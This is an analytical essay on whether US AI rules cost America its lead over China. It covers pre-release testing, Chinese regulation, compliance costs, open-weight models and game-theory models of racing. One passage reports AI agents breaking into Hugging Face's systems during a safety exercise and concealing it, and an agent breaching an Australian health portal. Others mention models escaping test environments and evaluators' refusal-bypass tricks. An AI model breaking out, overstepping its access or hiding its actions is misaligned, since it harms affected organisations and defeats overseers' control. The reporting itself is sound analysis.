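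The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes this as 30 days before a broader release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, more precisely describes it as up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", a selected group that also receives it early. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days if those partners need time too.

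Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The abandoned draft had a similar disclaimer, so the shorter window is the main change that outsiders can identify. Trump didn't publicly estimate how much of its lead the United States would have lost with a 90-day window, or explain why 30 days would be safe. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the detailed framework for the tests, but didn't publish it.

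In November, just after the Republicans' midterm defeat, Trump sounded more willing to regulate. Ross Douthat, a newspaper columnist, asked him in an interview about working with Democrats on AI safety (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*). Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", but he didn't want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He added, "And China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

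Douthat objected that Beijing did have the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that in China whatever President Xi says is law, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. In September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. Trump is right that Xi's power is far less constrained than an American president's, but Chinese AI companies still face written regulations. They also face the risk that the leadership will turn on them, as it did on the technology industry in 2021, when a crackdown cut about $1 trillion from the value of Chinese companies.

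### What happened when China regulated

The day after Trump signed the order, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the best-known reply to the competitiveness argument, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). He writes that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States in that time.

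The Chinese government began regulating AI in 2021 with rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or videos a user sees. It then restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. It has since issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The early ones mainly protected censorship. In the past two years the government has also required labels on AI-generated content and addressed psychological harm to users and job losses.

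The 2023 measures on generative AI have had the greatest effect. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a company must register it with the government and test it extensively. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. Companies must screen their training data in a similar way. A technical standard from 2024 also limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

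Because of these duties, some companies waited several months for permission to release their models, and others moved from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology. China's best models were already far behind America's when the measures took effect in mid-2023, and the gap seemed likely to grow.

At the time, some Americans found China's rules reassuring. The *Regulate or Compete?* post quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought China was "perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." to get systems that served the state better. It also argued that American chip controls all but guaranteed that China would lack the chips for the next generation of models. But Chinese companies began to produce models that competed with American ones and were more efficient. DeepSeek's models alarmed investors in early 2025, and American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions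 of dollars.

Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused this. He thinks policy matters much less than capital, researchers and computing power, and China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He also credits Chinese officials' approach to regulation, which they call "small, fast, flexible". They issued narrow rules one after another, reused what worked, and left many details to technical standards that companies and researchers helped write. In 2022 they had only a crude understanding of algorithms. After years of meeting with companies and reviewing test results, they understood the technology much better and enforced the rules more reasonably.

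China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still make fast progress. Without the rules, Chinese companies might have caught up even sooner, and some of those that left generative AI might have built good models, but there is no way to test this.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, China was catching up, which is in some ways easier than staying ahead because followers can copy proven methods. Second, the 2023 measures don't cover research and development, so a Chinese laboratory waiting for permission to release one model could keep working on the next. China's record is therefore much better evidence about the effects of checks before release than about the effects of limits on training.

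Trump's order also provides for testing before release, but the testing is much lighter, which strengthens Sheehan's argument. If months of compulsory political testing didn't stop Chinese companies from catching up, 30 days of voluntary security testing are unlikely to make American companies fall behind. But Sheehan also warns that some proposed rules would burden companies with paperwork without reducing risks.

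### How long is the lead?

Trump told reporters on 26 September, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and added that some people say two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Independent measurements have tended to be lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it used the same index to compare open-weight models from every country with the best models of any kind, and found an average gap of about three months. Some of those open-weight models were American, such as Meta's, which is one reason the three-month figure doesn't measure how far China trails the frontier.

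The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its December 2025 trends report. That figure also compares models by how developers release them rather than by country, though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and several American ones across 19 tests. The American models did better overall, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. A difference in scores doesn't convert directly into a lead in months, because the weaker side might close it in one release or take a year.

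These measurements all predate Mythos. Sheehan thinks American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, citing Mythos as an example, but the Washington Post's July article described a narrowing gap. Both can be true, since a country can pull ahead in cybersecurity while its rival catches up in everyday uses.

Part of the difference between Trump's figure and Epoch's may come from models that the public can't use. In May, Anthropic still hadn't made Mythos widely available, though officials were talking about its abilities. Comparing an unreleased American model with a released Chinese one gives a longer lead than comparing two released models. That comparison may also be unfair, because Chinese companies can hold models back too. Trump also had a reason to choose a high number, since he gave his estimate while explaining why he didn't want to share technology with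 China.

The competitiveness argument gets weaker as the lead gets longer. If America is a year and a half ahead, a 30-day wait would use up about an eighteenth of the lead, even if every day of waiting shortened it by a day. It is therefore hard to see why Trump, who claims a very long lead, fears that modest rules will lose it. The argument would be stronger from someone who believed the lead was three months and shrinking.

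### How much a rule would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, estimated that the kinds of safety rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. These included publishing safety plans and testing for catastrophic risks. He put the American advantage in computing power at roughly tenfold. Losing 1% of that would leave a 9.9-fold advantage, so he thought the effect too small to matter.

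His estimate is useful for rules of that kind, but it is a rough judgment that he didn't base on companies' accounts. It also treats the cost as money. A safety test may delay a product or take up the time of senior engineers whom a company can't easily replace, and a percentage of training cost doesn't capture either effect well. The estimate is also of little use for judging stricter rules, such as licenses or limits on training.

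European estimates of compliance costs for ordinary AI products are higher as a share of development costs. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance, or about 4%. Outside verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The percentages don't transfer to frontier models, which cost vastly more to develop than high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications.

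A worked example shows what a percentage could mean in time. Suppose that the best American models are six months ahead and that a developer has a fixed budget, so that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of computing power. Suppose also that the computing power used to train the best models grows fourfold each year, near the bottom of the range that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. If a rule raises the cost of development by a share *c*, the developer gets the computing power it wanted with a delay of

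ln(1 + *c*) / ln(4) years.

A rule that raised the cost of development by 1% would use up less than three days of the six-month lead, and one that raised it by 10% would use up about 25 days. The rule would have to double the cost to use up the entire lead.

A required test before release, by contrast, can delay a model's release without slowing research. A company that finishes a model on 1 March might have to wait until 31 March to release it. Its researchers can still start on the next model on 2 March and, as long as the rule covers only release, use the finished one to help them. The next model is then ready when it would have been without the test, but it also comes out 30 days late. The public lead falls from six months to five and stays there, while the lead inside the laboratory doesn't change.

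The loss would be far greater if researchers had to stop work during the test. A company that produced two models a year would lose about 60 days of research annually, which would use up the six-month lead in three years.

| Rule | Loss from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1% added to development cost | less than 3 days, once |
| 10% added to development cost | about 25 days, once |
| 30-day test, research continues | 30 days in public release, once |
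| 30-day test, research stops | 30 days for every model |

The example assumes that progress depends on computing power, that Chinese developers bear no costs of their own, and that a late release has no effect on research. A company that loses a month of sales has less money for its next model. But companies already test their models before release, and a government test that ran at the same time would delay a release by less than 30 days. Chinese developers also learn from American models once they can use them, so a later release can delay them too.

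Sacks's point about small updates applies here. A 30-day wait for two big models a year is tolerable, but if a company improved its model every week and each improvement had to wait, it would struggle to fix faults that users reported, including security flaws. That is a good reason to exempt minor updates, which officials said the May draft already did. Rules that deliberately slow development, such as a halt to training, belong in the last row of the table or below it, and this reasoning doesn't show that they would have little effect on the US lead.

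### Where the costs could be serious

A developer may have to satisfy California, New York, Illinois, the federal government and the European Union, each with its own forms and deadlines. If ten rules each added 2% to the original cost, the total would be 20%, and the formula above gives a delay of about 48 days, over a quarter of a six-month lead. Much of the work may overlap, since a company can use the same safety test for several regulators, but it has to find out whether each of them accepts it. The technology companies that want a single federal rule have a reasonable case on this point, whatever the merits of the rule they prefer.

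Small companies also suffer more from costs that don't depend on a company's size. A study for the European Commission estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Google would hardly notice that expense, but a start-up might have to give up an engineer or two. Evidence from Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, suggests that such costs can change an industry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the available apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been useless or intrusive, but the paper concluded that consumers lost valuable products as well.

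Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does with its heaviest duties. Start-ups that build on someone else's model don't train one above California's computing threshold, so the law doesn't apply to them directly. However, the exemption also means that a small company with a dangerous model would face fewer duties.

American rules could also drive customers to Chinese models, even while American ones remain better. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, made this argument against the Trump administration in an August letter (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. The government also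 asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The senators wrote that customers who fear another sudden shutdown have a reason to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones.

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, told Gioino that the senators were missing the main attraction of Chinese models. Companies choose them because they are cheap and because engineers can download the weights and adapt them to a particular job. The food delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. Exame reported that in May the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but they can switch easily, and many had evidently chosen Chinese models before Trump signed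 the order.

Bresnick did agree that unpredictable policy made the problem worse. This is a reason for clear rules at least as much as for fewer rules. A company and its customers can plan around a 30-day test if they know about it a year in advance, but they can't plan around an order that takes a model away overnight. Gillibrand and her colleagues were seeking this kind of clarity when they asked which standards officials use to call a model a security risk, which agencies decide, and how a company can appeal.

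Relying on Chinese suppliers carries a similar risk. Bresnick said there was already talk in China of denying foreigners access to its most advanced models. A company like DoorDash could keep running the weights it had downloaded, but it might "wake up one day" to find that the updates had stopped.

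## Which AI risks can American rules reduce without China?

A rule that barely shrinks the American lead in AI must still reduce the harm it targets. Whether it can do that without China's cooperation depends mostly on where the people who could prevent the harm live and do business. American law binds an employer in Ohio and an AI lab in San Francisco, and it has some influence over a Chinese company that wants American customers. It can do very little about someone in a third country who has downloaded a Chinese model.

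### How far American law reaches

| Aim | Who or what American rules can reach | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children and consumers | Companies that serve Americans, and the app stores that carry their products | Models that people run on their own computers |
| Prevent discrimination | Employers, lenders and landlords in America, whichever model they use | Almost nothing |
| Make developers transparent | Developers that do business in America | Foreign laboratories that do no business there |
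| Prevent accidents caused by American models | The developer's tests, security and incident reports, wherever the harm would fall | Altered copies of American open-weight models |
| Prevent misuse of open-weight models | American releases, American hosting sites and American business users | Chinese models that people download elsewhere |
| Prevent loss of control of a model built in China | Some of the chips and rented computing power behind it, and defenses at home | How the laboratory trains, tests and contains the model |

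California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. It covers anyone who offers such a chatbot in the state, so a Chinese company has the same duties as an American one. A company with no assets in America might ignore a judgment, but Congress could require app stores to remove its product. Some teenagers will run an open-weight model on their own computers instead, though probably far fewer than would use an app.

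Discrimination involves China even less. A bank that used a Chinese model to turn away Black applicants would break the same lending laws as one that used an American model, because the bank makes the decision. The obstacles to reducing discrimination are domestic. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a policy's unequal effects without proof of intent, and software bias often takes that form. In ChinaFile's collection of expert comments, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor writes that the US has generally relied on the "light and uneven discipline" of older law.

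Transparency rules work on any developer that needs the American market, but a Chinese laboratory that gives away its model weights and sells nothing in the United States can ignore them. Rules against accidents also protect people in other countries, because they are safer when American developers contain their models properly.

### Restricting Chinese models in America

The United States can keep Chinese models out of much of its economy. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Commerce Department can also block transactions in technology from countries it designates as foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

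So far the government has done less about AI models. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and outside services that use DeepSeek's model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The department feared that sensitive data would end up in China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to the company, but a weaker reason to avoid the downloaded weights, which an agency can run on its own server without sending anything back. The agency would still have to worry about hidden faults in the model.

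Officials have considered wider measures. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, listed procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings among the options. It also described the Entity List as a way to block American access to Chinese models. That probably overstates the list's effect, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company.

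Even a complete American ban on an open-weight model would have a limited effect on misuse. The government could order Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models, to take the model down. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and anyone who already has the model's files can pass them on. American companies would mostly obey the ban, but a criminal group in another country wouldn't have to, and it could still use the model to attack an American hospital.

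Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can make matters worse, because some people who have no supervised way to use a model will run it on private machines where nobody can monitor them. This is plausible for ordinary businesses, which might otherwise use a cloud service that keeps records, but it matters less for attackers, who would avoid such a service anyway.

Washington can also act before a Chinese model exists. For example, the chip licenses it introduced in November cover data centers that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Such a rule may slow the training of future models, but it doesn't affect models that Chinese companies have already published.

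### What an open-weight release changes

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the copies. The main safeguard left is any training it gave the model to refuse dangerous requests, and users can often undo that training with little effort.

The Beijing company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In cybersecurity it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

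GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the tester worded the request. The model refused most questions that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing software attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered these questions and how fully, but not whether the answers were right, so the test can't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

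CAISI ran these tests with the model's own safeguards in place and treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Someone who removed the safeguards first would find misuse easier.

In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately vulnerable, so the result applies to small, badly protected organizations, of which there are many. Moonshot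 has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If ten developers restrict a capability and an eleventh publishes it, the capability is still generally available. American rules can cover American releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, proposes that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. But Chinese companies now dominate open models, as Chan points out in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, so an American rule of that kind would miss most of the strongest open models.

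American restrictions still give defenders time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws. Later attacks will also be cheaper. One run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.2 didn't get as far.

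### The shared-risk argument

At the Sanders panel, Xue Lan summarized the case for cooperation when he said "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". According to the transcript in Pekingnology, he was explaining why safety is one of the two countries' mutual interests. The argument has four premises when written out in full.

1. Some AI harms cross borders.
2. Developers in America and in China could both cause them.
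3. Neither country can bring the whole risk down to an acceptable level with its own rules.
4. Each country will do enough about its own part only if the two governments talk.

If all four are true, the United States needs dialogue with China. Others make parts of the same case. In the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) writes of "risks that know no borders" and wants to keep them out of bargaining over tariffs and chips. A contributor to ChinaFile observes that both countries have an interest in keeping frontier models from helping a non-state group make biological weapons.

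The first two premises have become much harder to dispute since the summer. In July, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to conceal the break-in, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

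Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that incident crossed a border only because the company serves developers worldwide. The Australian incident is a clear case of cross-border risk, because an American company's system entered the computers of an allied government.

Both cases deserve attention from Americans who think of AI risk as something that might come from China. They don't show that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones. OpenAI's agents are among the most capable in the world, and the public learned of these breaches because somebody disclosed them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet. Similar accidents in China might never become public.

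The incidents also weaken the case for waiting. Congress could require American developers to contain agents during tests and to report any escape quickly. Such a rule would have applied to the companies involved with or without China's cooperation.

### How much risk would be left?

An example with invented numbers helps test the claim that neither country can do enough alone. Suppose Americans face 100 units of serious AI risk, 70 from American developers and 30 from Chinese developers. An American rule that halves the American part leaves 35 + 30 = 65 units.

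Whether 65 is good enough depends on the target. If Americans would accept 80, they need no further cuts. If they would accept only 50, American rules would have to cut the American part by about 71% instead of half. If the target is 20, no rule for American developers can reach it, because the Chinese part alone is 30.

The answer changes a great deal with the shares:

| American and Chinese shares | Risk left after halving the American share | Risk left if the American share fell to zero |
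|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 55 | 10 |
| 70 and 30 | 65 | 30 |
| 50 and 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 30 and 70 | 85 | 70 |

Nobody knows how much of each risk comes from American AI and how much from Chinese AI, and the shares must differ from one risk to another. The American share is probably large for accidents with highly capable agents, since American companies build most of the strongest ones. The Chinese share is probably larger for misuse of open-weight models.

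The simple sum also leaves out substitution. Suppose that 40 of the 70 American units come from people misusing American models and 30 from accidents. The rule halves both, which removes 20 units of misuse and 15 of accidents. If half of the prevented misuse moves to Chinese open-weight models, 10 units return, and the total is 75 instead of 65. Accidents don't shift in this way, because preventing one at an American laboratory doesn't cause another in China.

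So the third premise is true only for ambitious targets. Someone who fears human extinction will set the target very low, and American rules alone can't meet it. But the rule in the example still removes 25 to 35 units, which is worthwhile even if what remains is too high.

### What China does for its own reasons

The risk from Chinese AI could fall even without an agreement, because an epidemic or a runaway AI would endanger China too. Thorbecke reports that in July Xi Jinping said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far.

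China's early AI rules were largely about political content, but its officials have also begun to address catastrophic risk. Their main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by two bodies under the country's internet regulator. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes version 2.0 as non-binding but says it may preview technical standards and regulations. That version grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing research group, reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats.

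AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Chinese official bodies have also proposed eight security standards for AI agents, six of them planned for the next year or two. The standards mostly concern everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. The OpenAI incidents involved similar failures, so the standards could be useful outside China too.

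Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. Xue told the panel that a group of them had signed an updated set at a Shanghai conference in 2025. Their record is mixed. According to Thorbecke's summary, Concordia AI's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but that only five of the ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Concordia AI's newsletter has since noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and curbs on cyber offense in Kimi.

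Some Chinese assessments are discouraging. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought such a loss unlikely in the near term, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

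The measure that could matter most to Americans is a draft that two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to control exports of 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful cyber abilities, including systems that often escape from a test environment or copy themselves. Exporters would need a license for other frontier models, including those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. California and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold, and there is no public sign that anyone negotiated this.

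A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that the controls aim to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Beijing probably has other motives too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years Beijing has used this export list to gain leverage from technologies that other countries depend on. Whatever Beijing's motives, Americans would benefit from the controls for as long as it kept them.

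China's proposed AI export controls probably would not close the open-weight channel. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licenses for open-source AI. Colville thinks the main question is whether these licenses will be mere paperwork or a real means of control. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that companies have had to register covered exports since the day of the announcement, and that the public could comment until 15 November.

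Beijing has so far tolerated open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and that they like open models for reasons that include the goodwill earned by sharing them. But Beijing can't recall a published model either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. If Chinese officials start to fear that others could use a Chinese model to harm China, they may restrict releases without any request from Washington.

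### Does a shared risk require dialogue?

Neighbors in a row of terraced houses can reduce their shared fire risk by fitting smoke alarms and paying for a fire station, without talking to the man at number 12. But they need to talk to him if he keeps gasoline in a cellar that nobody else can enter. Similarly, the United States can protect itself against some AI risks, though not all, without talking to China. The premise that each country will do enough only if the two governments talk is therefore the weakest of the four.

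Resilience means reducing harm when prevention fails. Software companies can repair flaws faster, hospitals can practice working without their computers, and firms that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. These measures help against a dangerous model from any country. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the world was months away from AI that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributes slow preparations to infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk. Americans can fix at least the infighting without China.

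But four to seven months is a short time for a rural hospital with old equipment and no security staff. American checks on DNA orders don't stop someone from ordering from a careless supplier abroad. Nobody has shown that any defense would work against a superintelligent system that had escaped human control.

Allies can help find out what Chinese models do. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, without needing talks with Beijing. But they depended on what Moonshot had made available, and could run only some tests because of how the company hosted the model. They cannot examine a model that a Chinese laboratory uses only internally, and allies have no more power than Washington to order that laboratory to stop.

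China's own rules could do the most to reduce the risk that comes from China, but Americans can't choose what those rules prioritize or easily check how China enforces them. For example, a Chinese ban on exporting AI with strong cyber abilities would keep it from foreign criminals but leave it available to Chinese state hackers.

Dialogue could help with some of the remaining risks, mainly by giving each side information it can't get from outside. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and shut down an American hospital, a quick explanation from Beijing might keep Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. Matt Sheehan, whom Thorbecke quotes, thinks that without dialogue, leaders will assume the other side is giving up on safety in a race to build the most powerful system. Thorbecke worries that such suspicion will become an excuse for speeding up recklessly. That is a good reason to talk,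 but talks reduce the danger only if they change somebody's behavior. China might take the same steps out of self-interest without talks, or refuse to do more even with them.

The case for dialogue with China is strongest for the risk that a Chinese laboratory loses control of a powerful model, because the alternatives to dialogue are weakest there. The people able to shut the model down would be in China, and American officials would at least need to know whom to call. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

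## When does it pay to regulate if the rival does not?

An American AI rule can make Americans safer but also help Chinese developers catch up. Whether the rule is worth having depends on the size of each effect and on what China does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work this out.

### A model with two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to adopt a rule such as a test before release. They share the risk, so either country's rule makes both safer. Three numbers describe the situation:

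- *b* is the benefit that each country gets from one country's rule.
- *c* is the competitive cost to a country that regulates while its rival does not.
- *g* is what a country gains, in customers or time, by staying unregulated while its rival regulates.

If both regulate, neither has a handicap, so there is no competitive cost and each gets the benefit of two rules. These are the American payoffs, and China's mirror them:

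| | China regulates | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | 2*b* | *b* − *c* |
| **US does not** | *b* + *g* | 0 |

If China regulates, the United States gets 2*b* by regulating and *b* + *g* by not regulating, so it does better by regulating when *b* is greater than *g*. If China doesn't regulate, the United States gets *b* − *c* by regulating and 0 otherwise, so it does better by regulating when *b* is greater than *c*. China's gain from staying unregulated affects whether China will follow, but not whether the United States benefits from regulating alone, unless Washington minds a rival's gains for their own sake.

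Two comparisons with two possible results each make four cases. The table gives an example of each, again with American payoffs.

| Case | *b*, *c*, *g* | Both regulate | Only the US | Only China | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate anyway | 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance | 3, 5, 2 | 6 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Temptation | 3, 5, 4 | 6 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Free-riding | 3, 1, 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

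The United States gets 6 instead of 4 by regulating if China does, and 2 instead of 0 if China doesn't, so regulating is better either way. The same reasoning applies to China, and both countries regulate without needing talks first. Talks might still improve the rules.

**Assurance.** Regulating now pays only in company. If China regulates, the United States prefers 6 to 5, but if China doesn't, it prefers 0 to −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. How sure does Washington have to be? If *p* is the probability that China regulates, regulating is better when

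*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *g*),

which here is 2/3. At 60% confidence, regulating is worth 2.8 on average and staying out is worth 3. Cooperation is necessary in this case, but it can be modest. A Chinese rule that Americans could see officials enforcing would be enough, because neither country wants to drop its rule while the other keeps one.

**Temptation** is the prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets 7 instead of 6 by staying unregulated if China regulates, and 0 instead of −2 if China doesn't. Both countries therefore stay unregulated and get 0, although each would get 6 if both regulated. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will regulate still gains by staying unregulated. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking an agreement makes keeping it the better choice when the other side keeps it too. If a country loses more than 2 for staying unregulated,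 whatever its rival does, regulating is always its better choice.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a penalty of this kind. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier models, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The threat would work better on China than on the United States, because American companies design most of those chips. China would therefore want some other assurance that the United States would comply.

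In the free-riding case, the United States gets a payoff of 2 if it regulates alone and 0 if neither country regulates. If China regulates, the United States gets 6 by regulating too and 7 by staying out. The likely result is that one country regulates and the other benefits from the added safety without regulating. Each country would rather be the free-rider, so each has a reason to claim that it will never regulate, but if both hold out, both get 0. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Regulating is worthwhile for the United States here even if China does not, though it may feel unfair. Cooperation would raise the American payoff from 2 to 6.

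*c* and *g* often arise from the same event, because a customer lost by a regulated American company may go to a Chinese one. If *c* and *g* are equal, only the regulate-anyway and temptation cases are possible. Assurance requires a country to fear being overtaken more than it values overtaking, and free-riding requires the opposite.

The model also assumes that a rule brings its full benefit even if only one country adopts it. That is reasonable for accidents at American laboratories, but much less reasonable for open-weight models because of their weakest-link problem. Suppose a rule does nothing until both countries have it. With the regulate-anyway numbers (3, 1, 1), regulating alone now brings −1 instead of 2, while regulating together still brings 6. This is now an assurance problem, even though the rule costs no more than before.

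### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best known of the more detailed models of such races. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

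Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and abilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas put the probability of disaster at zero if nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own ability, and to 42% if everybody knows every team's ability. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%, which is an argument for better relations even without a treaty.

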